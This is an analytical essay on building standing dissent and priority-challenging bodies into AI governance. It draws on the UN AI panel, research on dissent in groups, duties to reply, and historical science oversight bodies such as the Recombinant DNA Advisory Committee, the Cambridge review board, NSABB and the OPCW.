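Ressa said that dissent within the panel "stays visible" during drafting, but Tucker and colleagues found only a general disclaimer in the published report that no member need endorse every point. Ressa also called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since forty people could agree only on the best-supported claims. Limiting a consensus report to such claims is sensible, but it is likely to remove unpopular views about what the field neglects before publication.

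Others complain that the panel is too timid. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called its report "toothless" and blamed the panel's lack of authority. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. He may be right about a panel that needs governments, including those of the US and China, to accept its facts. A body that challenged priorities would have to accept more hostility, because its job would require telling people that they should be working on something else.

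### The expertise dilemma

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Even excellent computer scientists outside a company may not know how it trained its model. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. An oversight body that excludes everyone with company ties will probably make technical mistakes that give companies an excuse to ignore it, but if it includes such people, critics will have good reason to question their independence.

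Britain faced this problem in 2023, when the government created the Frontier AI Taskforce to examine the most capable models. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected that it included several adherents of effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing AI risk. Its chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, had stakes in AI companies and agreed to sell those in firms that built foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most current AI products. Selling shares to remove a financial interest does nothing about shared beliefs. But the taskforce grew into a government institute that recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could hardly have tested the companies' models without such recruits.

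Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations for every member. Their own article discloses that Virginia Dignum, one of the five co-authors, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The editors add that their publication has received funding from the Omidyar Network, which is related to one of the panel's donors.

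Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Daylian Cain and two colleagues had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the added exaggeration.

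Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision that affects one's own interests, works well when the decision is narrow. An expert with shares in a drug company can leave the room while a committee discusses that company's drug. Recusal is much harder to apply to the UN panel because general-purpose AI is the main topic of its report. If Barral stepped aside whenever a discussion affected Google DeepMind, she would miss most of the panel's discussions. If she stepped aside only when someone named the company, she could still help decide questions that affect all developers, which may matter more to her employer.

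A body that challenges priorities would do better to treat company employees as witnesses. They could explain how their models work, correct factual errors in a draft and answer questions in public, but they would leave before the members decided what to object to. The body would get much of their knowledge without giving them a vote. The employees could still choose what to tell it, so the body would also need former employees and its own technical staff to notice what was missing.

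Cooling-off periods try to limit companies' influence on overseers by making people wait between working for a company and overseeing it, or the other way round, but the rules are often weak. Rishi Sunak, whose government set up the British taskforce, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, fifteen months after leaving office. The committee that reviewed such jobs told him not to lobby the government for the companies, but it had no power to stop him from taking the jobs. Strict rules have drawbacks too. A researcher who has been away from a frontier developer for two years has never worked on its current models, and a ban on returning could mean giving up a great deal of pay. One compromise is a short wait before joining the body and a longer one after leaving it, since the hope of a future job probably influences people more than loyalty to an old employer.

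Under pooled funding, contributors pay into a common fund and can't earmark their money for particular work. Tucker and colleagues recommend it for the UN panel, so that no government's support is tied to a specific output. It would not have protected Bustani, because the OPCW already had a common budget and the United States could still threaten to withhold its contribution. A body also needs a cap on each contributor's share and a financial reserve. If nobody paid more than 10% and the reserve covered a year's spending, the body could lose its largest contributor and carry on unchanged for ten years. The difficulty is finding at least ten contributors at the start, when the UN panel has named only four.

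Mixing disciplines is the only one of these remedies that addresses the field's own opinion. The UN panel already includes a philosopher, doctors, an expert on children's rights and a journalist, who is a co-chair. These members are probably responsible for much of what the report covers besides frontier models. Critics still found that the interests of the best-known AI researchers had shaped its emphasis, perhaps because people from other fields defer to specialists on technical points, and many arguments about priorities begin with one. Outsiders also have professional interests. An expert on children's rights, for example, is more likely than most to conclude that the field neglects children. A mixed body would therefore need members from several fields who disagree with one another, and enough technical staff of its own to check developers' claims about what is possible.

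## What it means to challenge a field's priorities

A body with secure funding and no ties to industry could still spend all its time checking whether companies follow rules or summarising what researchers have found. Both jobs are useful, but it could do them perfectly and still miss what the field neglects.

Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. An auditor watches the tests, repeats some of them and confirms that the developer kept its promise. The developer has never studied what happens to teenagers who talk to its models for four hours a day, but the auditor doesn't report this because the developer never promised to study it.

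Suppose a scientific panel reviews the evidence on mistakes that AI makes in hospitals. The panel's members read every published study, weigh them fairly and correctly conclude that the evidence is limited. But AI companies may hold millions of records of doctors asking their models for advice, and it isn't the panel's job to ask the companies why they haven't studied those records.

To challenge a field's priorities well, someone has to identify a neglected question, explain why it matters and say who could do something about it. They also need evidence that the question is neglected, which is harder to provide than it sounds. A small number of papers doesn't show that there should be more, because the topic may be unimportant or hopeless, or researchers in another field may already be working on it.

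### What AI researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the field studies. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. They divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions, which gave the companies 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. They then used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

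They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use a product, such as misinformation, invented facts, and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4% of all the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The companies had about nine papers on medicine and eight on misinformation. They had six on how models influence people's behaviour, against 16 from the universities, and none of these covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. The companies' safety research was mostly about testing models and getting them to behave as intended (alignment).

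The percentages are probably too low. The search terms for medicine were words like "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. It also missed research that companies didn't publish. In March 2025, the last month of the sample, OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab published an experiment with nearly 1,000 people on how chatbots affect loneliness and emotional dependence, which is the kind of research Strauss and colleagues wanted.

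Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology preoccupied with extinction. But universities, which don't sell chatbots, did only slightly better. A simpler explanation for the academics is that they can't get the data, since companies rarely share records of how people use their products. The companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities. The study is therefore better evidence that hardly anybody publishes on AI in everyday use than that companies care less about safety than academics do.

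Companies build most notable AI models, but they write a much smaller share of AI papers and fund a smaller share still. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that about 28% of papers on language processing had at least one author from industry, and under 3% had only industry authors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the proportion of AI papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% by 2022.

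Companies have more influence than these shares suggest. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the companies' papers received about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000, although the universities had published more than twice as many papers. Joint papers by companies and universities have also become more common since about 2017, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier findings that research involving companies increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods.

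*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences has fallen from its peak between 2018 and 2021. The decline may be due more to secrecy than to companies doing less research, since Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. A company that stops publishing can still shape the field through its products and hiring.

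### The field's own agenda

AI safety researchers have also written down what they think the field should study. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, governments and universities, including several in China. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, had written a draft, which it revised after several rounds of comments to reflect "points of broad consensus". The paper groups the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

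The agenda is serious and broader than critics of the field might expect. For example, it calls for field tests of AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy. But the participants limited it to technical safety research and excluded policy research, so they had little occasion to ask who benefits from AI.

The Singapore Consensus also highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rival developers can share at little disadvantage to themselves, just as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. This is a sensible way to get competitors to cooperate, but a critic would be at least as interested in research that might cost a developer money, such as studies of whether its most engaging product harms its heaviest users.

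Participants in a second meeting, in May 2026, filled some of the gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) promotes societal resilience (preparing society for AI's failures and misuse) from a subsection to a fourth main area. It calls for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health and for better ways to measure sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

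So the field added several of the topics that Strauss and colleagues had found missing, and no official body made it do so. This is good evidence against the premise that the AI community doesn't correct itself. But the 2026 update also reports that, in the meantime, chatbots had been involved in suicides and many more people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. The field broadened its agenda after people had been hurt, and a good challenger would have pushed it to do so earlier.

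The 2026 update lists urgent research in seven areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, but doesn't rank them. An agenda like this can grow every year without anyone having to give anything up, so it doesn't show how the field would choose between two projects that need the same researchers.

### Three complaints about the field

Critics disagree about what the AI community neglects. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the dispute between people who work on AI's present harms and people who worry about losing control of it in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They stress that these camps are partly caricatures and that many researchers fit neither.

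Critics in the first camp say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people AI is already hurting, such as those denied jobs or loans by biased algorithms. They think the people who worry about extinction are too alike, mostly well-educated white men from rich countries, who would probably be the last to suffer from AI. They also suspect that frightening stories about superintelligence help companies by making their products sound powerful.

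People in the other camp think the field neglects catastrophic risk because it is busy building products. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI much more capable than people would share their goals, and this camp thinks fixing today's biases is pointless if that problem is ignored. Some of them work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's alignment methods hold up, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

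Governments of poorer countries often complain that both camps are arguing about the dangers of something their citizens can hardly use. More than two billion people have no internet access. AI can help poor people when someone builds it for them. Since 2021, for example, the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is valuable where there are few radiologists. But companies have little reason to build for people who can't pay, and safety rules written in rich countries could make such tools more expensive.

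These complaints are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. Bristow and colleagues point out that the two camps they describe support many of the same policies and both think companies take responsibility too lightly. But some conflicts are real, including the one over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A university in Malawi might depend on a free model that it can adapt to local languages, while someone worried about engineered pandemics might want nobody to release a model that capable.

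A single body could press all three complaints if it raised objections one at a time and didn't try to rank the world's problems. It could often do this by holding people to their stated beliefs. For instance, without endorsing Hubinger's estimate, it could ask Anthropic how much of its computing power goes to preventing the disaster he fears. It could ask a company that advertises AI's benefits for global health how much of its health research concerns diseases that mainly affect poor people.

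This approach doesn't work on a company that promises nothing, so the body would have to base some objections on values the company doesn't share, and it should state those values openly. Bristow and colleagues trace part of the dispute to a difference in values over whether to help the greatest number of people, including future generations, or give priority to those who are worst off.

Reserving a third of the objections for each complaint would be a mistake, because it would build today's disputes into the institution and leave no room for new ones. The body could instead let any quarter of its members publish an objection under their own names once staff have checked the facts. In a body of twelve, three members could then raise a concern that the other nine thought misguided. The body would sometimes contradict itself, perhaps by criticising one developer for releasing a model and another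 for withholding one. That would be embarrassing, but less harmful than letting a majority turn its own views into doctrine.

### The Catholic devil's advocate

The best-known official dissenter was the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, formally called the Promoter of the Faith. Pope Sixtus V established the office in 1587, according to Catholic Online's *Advocatus Diaboli*. Its holder had to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by suggesting that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Molinari's *Devil's Advocate* notes that Pope Benedict XIV, who had once held the office, decreed in the eighteenth century that it must be autonomous.

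In 1983 Pope John Paul II reformed the process so that the promoter no longer acted as a legal adversary. He proclaimed 482 saints and performed 1,342 beatifications, the step before sainthood. Together these made up more than half of the Church's total since 1588, according to *John Paul II's Canonisation Policy* (Ciciliot, 2018). People sometimes tell this as a story about what happens when an institution gets rid of its official critic.

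The story is weaker than it sounds. The 1983 reform also halved the number of miracles a candidate needed and cut the waiting time after death from fifty years to five. John Paul II wanted more saints, and officials sped up cases from countries he planned to visit. The office also still exists, and according to Catholic World Report, its holder, now called the prelate theologian, still examines candidates' defects. Even if changing the promoter's role did produce more saints, nobody can check whether the Church made more mistakes.

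### Experiments on dissent

Experiments allow a fairer comparison. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, describes two of hers in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, begun in 1998, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person deserved. All the participants favoured a low award. The researchers wrote all the arguments that participants saw, so that in some groups nobody appeared to disagree, while in others one supposed member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

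The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. But people who faced the sincere dissenter wrote down more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would help a group more if she believed her own arguments. In every group, an accomplice typed the same comments about a management problem. In some groups she simply dissented. In the rest, the researchers told her to play devil's advocate, and the participants knew that she agreed with her arguments, knew that she disagreed with them, or didn't know what she thought. Participants proposed more and better solutions when she simply dissented, but not when she played devil's advocate, even if they knew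 that she believed her arguments.

Nemeth had doubted the devil's advocate technique for years before testing it, and these experiments measured people's ideas, not whether groups reached correct decisions. Other research has been more favourable. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing choice when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite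 option. An assigned critic is probably better than no critic, but less useful than someone who really disagrees.

Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups each member had only part of the information, so they could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew.

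| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and shared more of the information they had. The difference between 7% and 26% could be partly luck, because it was only just statistically significant. A 1985 experiment also found no benefit from disagreement.

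An AI system can play part of the critic's role. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups a similar hiring task. Of the groups without help, 33% chose correctly, compared with 57% of those with an AI facilitator that had no access to the answer. The facilitator argued for alternatives when a group agreed too quickly, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so it isn't clear how much the arguing contributed.

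Executives might discount objections from a standing body of critics because objecting would be its members' job, just as participants in Nemeth's experiments on dissent seem to have discounted a devil's advocate. The founders could reduce this problem by appointing people who held their objections before anyone paid them to, and by letting them choose their own topics. Members should also say publicly when they think the field has got something right, because a critic who sometimes agrees is more believable.

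### Other ways to build in dissent

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or system, and AI companies already use red teams to find ways to make their models misbehave. A red team for priorities could take an agenda such as the Singapore Consensus, assume that researchers had completed everything on it, and write the most plausible account of how AI hurt people anyway. Any harm in that account that is missing from the agenda would be a candidate for a challenge. Nemeth's worry about role-playing applies here too, so the team should include people who really think the agenda is wrong.

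Minority reports let committee members who disagree with the majority publish their reasons. When a presidential commission investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman insisted on adding his own appendix. He reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights. Minority reports on AI could likewise preserve views that a consensus text leaves out.

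Lay members can ask why a problem matters without worrying about their standing in the field. But one lay member among a dozen specialists may stay silent, and anonymity may not help much. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. When an AI system rephrased the juniors' views and posted them as its own, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Appointing several lay members is probably better, so that none has to object alone.

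Researchers can't easily show that a neglected topic matters until somebody funds research on it, and a separate research budget would help with this. With $10 million a year, a body could fund 50 pilot studies at $200,000 each. The US Human Genome Project similarly set aside 3 to 5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions, although critics complained that this work had little effect on policy. Research on how people use AI would also need access to records that companies control. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving academics limited samples, accredited auditors more, and regulators the power to demand the rest.

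### The duty to reply

None of these methods makes anyone listen. A duty to reply would at least make people answer an objection publicly, though they wouldn't have to agree with it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents but can't regulate anybody. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days by law to say in writing whether the department will adopt it, and to explain any refusal.

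In England and Wales, a coroner who thinks that someone could prevent similar deaths must write to them, and they have 56 days to respond. There is no penalty for ignoring the letter, and many recipients have replied late or not at all. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing a list of those who had not replied. An AI oversight body could publish a list of those who miss its deadlines from its first day, at almost no cost.

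A company can also reply on time without giving a substantive answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies answer internal warnings in writing and record whether they accepted, overrode or ignored each one. They also want companies' answers to the public to include a responsible person, a date and a number, because a communications team can't easily supply these unless the company has made a real decision.

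Suppose the body objects that a developer has published nothing on people who use its chatbot for companionship. The developer would have to reply with specifics, not just "We take our users' wellbeing seriously." It might say that four researchers are working on the question, that the head of research will publish their results by June, and that the company won't share its records because users never consented. The body could then dispute the last point, for example by proposing to ask users for consent. Even a refusal would be useful, because journalists, legislators and the company's staff could judge the reasons.

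### Would outsiders waste experts' time?

Many AI researchers would object that outsiders will ask bad questions and that experts will have to drop their work to answer them. A bad objection written in an afternoon can take weeks to answer. Researchers could point, for example, to the American senator William Proxmire, who from 1975 gave monthly "Golden Fleece" awards to public spending he considered wasteful, including scientific research that sounded silly. One went to NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and Congress later cut off its funding for a year, until the astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded Proxmire to drop his opposition.

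The staff time needed to answer objections depends mostly on how many there are. If a body sent a company twelve a year, and each took five people two weeks to answer, the replies would take 120 weeks of staff time, a little over two years of one person's work. A large developer could easily spare this. If the body sent 1,200, the replies would take over 200 years of work and would be worthless. The body therefore needs a strict limit, which would also make its members think harder about what to ask. Small companies and university groups should get even fewer objections.

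Outsiders are sometimes right. In the late 1980s AIDS activists, many of them without scientific training, taught themselves how drug trials worked and argued that the rules excluded too many patients. Researchers came to accept several of their points, and activists joined the committees that planned the trials.

Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that even a mistaken challenge frees other people to question the majority. The job-candidate experiment supports this, but it doesn't justify careless objections. The mistaken dissenters knew as much as everyone else, and their groups had to talk until they reached a decision. A company that receives a confused letter doesn't have to discuss it and can have a lawyer reply.

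The better reply to the objection is that arguments about priorities are only partly technical. An AI researcher knows much more than a nurse about whether a method is likely to work, but has no special authority on whether the nurse's patients matter more than a faster coding assistant. A challenger who gets the technical part wrong should withdraw the challenge, but experts shouldn't get to settle the non-technical part just because they are experts.

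### How to tell whether a challenge was useful

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. That is a good start, but a company might announce a change it had already planned, or publicize a minor one, such as moving two people to a new team. To make this harder, the body could publish with each objection a forecast of what would happen without the objection, then check two years later how many researchers and how much computing power the topic had gained.

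A lottery would give stronger evidence. Members could agree on 20 neglected topics that seemed about equally worth raising, raise ten chosen at random, and keep the full list sealed. After three years they could compare the two groups. With so few topics, only a large effect would be detectable. If two of the ten topics held back had gained a serious research programme, about eight of the ten raised would need to have gained one for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Because the body would have to hold back ten good objections for three years, it should exclude urgent dangers from the lottery.

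More research on a topic is not always an improvement. If a challenge led a company to move 20 people from preventing cyberattacks to studying a problem that turned out to be trivial, the challenge did harm. The body should ask independent reviewers what the new work found and what the company gave up to do it. A challenge could still be worthwhile if the research showed that a widely feared problem was minor, since people could then stop worrying about it. It could even be worthwhile if the company refused to act and gave reasons good enough to change the challengers' minds.

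## Standing bodies that have questioned scientists

Officials have been appointing people to question scientists for half a century. Four examples from biology and chemistry are an American committee on gene splicing, a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, an American board on biosecurity, and the scientists who advise the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These bodies mostly considered whether a line of research was too dangerous and what precautions it needed. That is narrower than asking what a field neglects, but their record shows what makes scientists change their plans.

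### Asilomar and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 eleven prominent researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until after a conference on the risks, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

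The Berg letter is the best counterexample to the premise that one-off statements can't correct a field. It succeeded where the 2023 letter on pausing AI failed, probably because the signatories were giving up experiments of their own. Few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. The signatories also had a plan, asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so that October.

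About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier ones, and to keep postponing the most dangerous.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. They wanted to settle the question of laboratory accidents in three and a half days, and a broader agenda might have kept them from settling anything. But the Biological Weapons Convention came into force only a month later, and the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the conference, was starting to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

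The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee turned the Asilomar agreement into lasting rules. NIH issued the first guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. Shaw and colleagues write that the organisers of the 2026 Asilomar process on AI deliberately invoke this tradition, but those organisers have no comparable funder to enforce what they agree.

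Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, says that the containment framework was "relaxed within a decade as competitive pressures mounted". Competition certainly mattered. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take an experiment on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because the guidelines required very strict containment. Genentech, a young Californian company, avoided the requirement by building the gene from chemicals, and produced human insulin first. But years of experiments had also caused no known outbreak, and tests suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared, so it was better to have a committee that could loosen its rules than one that could not.

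The committee also took up the genetic engineering of people, one of the subjects that Asilomar had left out. In 1980 the leaders of Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter about it. A presidential commission studied the question, and the committee, which by then included members from outside science, set up a group to review human gene therapy. It debated proposed trials in public, including the first approved one, in 1990. The Asilomar meeting had ended in 1975, so without a standing committee there would have been no obvious place to send the question.

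NIH gradually wound the committee down. In 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing it, but after objections let it keep its public reviews and removed its power to approve trials. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. NIH then discovered that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's gene therapy reviews, which it thought duplicated other regulators' work. It also renamed the committee and gave it the broader job of advising on new technologies.

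The guidelines have outlasted the committee. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), compliance would remain a condition of funding, and each institution would still need its own biosafety committee.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for gene-splicing experiments that needed the second-highest level of containment. Some of its own biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and critics pointed out that the building had ants that nobody could get rid of. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, called public hearings. In July the city council asked Harvard and MIT to pause such experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause. The city manager appointed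 eight residents to advise on whether the work endangered public health.

None of the eight worked on gene splicing. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science, and their chairman ran a heating-oil business. They met about twice a week that autumn and spent more than 100 hours on the subject. They visited laboratories and questioned scientists on both sides. Towards the end they staged a mock trial, with themselves as the jury, in which supporters and opponents of the research argued their cases and cross-examined each other.

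In January 1977 the residents unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under NIH's guidelines, with extra safeguards such as having laboratories monitor workers' health and check that their bacteria were the right strains. They also wrote that such decisions must not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The council turned the recommendations into law in February. Unlike NIH's guidelines, the law covered private companies.

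Scientists had predicted that laypeople would panic or fail to understand the biology. The Cambridge residents did neither, but they had advantages that a lay panel on AI might lack. The question was narrow, they had months to study it, and Harvard's own dissenters could tell them when the university's case was weak. A panel that heard only from a company's employees might have reached the same verdict without learning of such weaknesses.

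The direct effect on research was modest. Harvard and MIT waited about seven months and accepted some additional rules. Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The universities were probably the main reason for that growth, but the law clearly didn't prevent it, and a company may prefer a clear local rule to the risk of another public fight.

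The residents' board recommended a permanent city committee to oversee the research, then disbanded as planned. That committee still reviews applications from laboratories.

The council had asked the residents only about public health, so they had no mandate to consider whether Harvard's biologists should be working on something else. Even so, the case is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical dispute if they have enough time and access to experts who disagree.

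### The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

The US government created its first standing board on the misuse of biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in 2004, almost thirty years after Asilomar. The NSABB advises federal agencies on research that could be used to cause harm, but it has no power over scientists or journals. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* describes it as a source of advice for both the government and researchers.

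The best-known case handled by the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity began in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams, one Dutch and one American, submitted papers on how bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. In December the board unanimously advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main conclusions but withhold details that might help someone cause a pandemic, the first time it had made such a recommendation. The journals held the papers back, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting about a year.

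Many flu researchers argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government also couldn't find a workable way to share the details only with people who had a good reason to see them. In March 2012, after considering revised papers and new information, the board voted 18 to 0 to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both appeared within three months.

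In a letter that became public, Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that NIH had arranged the meeting to produce the partial reversal. NIH denied it, and a partial reversal can be a sign of open-mindedness. Either way, NIH's role invited suspicion, because it had paid for the research and also ran the board. The charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* requires an NIH employee to call or approve every meeting and to approve every agenda.

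After November 2012 the board held no listed meeting for almost two years. In July 2014 NIH dismissed 11 of its longest-serving members. NIH described this as normal turnover, and many of them had served well beyond their original terms. But the charter lets members stay on after their terms expire until someone replaces them, which leaves those members with very little security. A fixed term doesn't fully protect members either. *Administration Takes Steps to Restructure Key NIH Advisory Committees* (Seger, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the administration removed all ten members of the NIH director's own advisory committee, whether or not their terms had ended.

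The board has had more effect on policy than on those two papers. The government published its first rules for overseeing this kind of research in March 2012, as the second review began. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for some experiments with flu and related viruses and asked the board how to assess them. The pause lasted three years. The board's work stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and resumed in February 2022, according to NSABB (2022).

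In 2023 the board recommended a single, broader set of rules. Virologists objected that these would cover too much useful work, such as vaccine development, and some said the board had too few virologists (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025, *Virologist Opinions*). The government asked for public comments, then adopted many of the recommendations in 2024. The virologists had a point about expertise, but they also had an interest in lighter rules. Walsh and Gronvall analysed interviews with 20 people, 19 of them academic virologists, and almost none of the interviewees thought any computer-based experiment should be off limits.

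The board is now nearly dormant. Congress made it a legal requirement in December 2022, according to Counsel Stack's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*. But NIH lists only five voting members, out of a possible 25, and no meetings since November 2024. The board's annual budget is $147,127, plus a fifth of one employee's time. Its charter was due to expire in April 2026 unless the government renewed it. The last task on its list was to work out how to reduce the risks of AI models that could help design dangerous pathogens.

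Others have taken over much of its responsibilities. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for research that "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". A new government board will review borderline proposals and advise the funding agencies, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The White House science office will convene officials to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

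The new policy shows that a funder can act much faster than an adviser but can also get a lot wrong. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that the policy defined several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the response to future outbreaks. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), agencies had already paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict.

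### The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board

The Chemical Weapons Convention needs scientific advice because chemists keep inventing new compounds and new ways to make them. France suggested a scientific council in 1987, while governments were still negotiating the treaty. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* explains how governments kept the wording vague so that each could interpret it differently. They then failed for four years to agree on the details, particularly on how to divide responsibility between member states and the Director-General. But the treaty required a board, so they had to settle the matter once it came into force, and did so within about seven months. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such requirement, and its members are still negotiating over an advisory mechanism.

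The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members. The Director-General appoints them from governments' nominees, and they can serve up to two three-year terms. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), they serve as independent experts and may come from universities, chemical companies or military organisations. They report on new science and assess inspection methods, and the Director-General can set up temporary groups to study particular topics.

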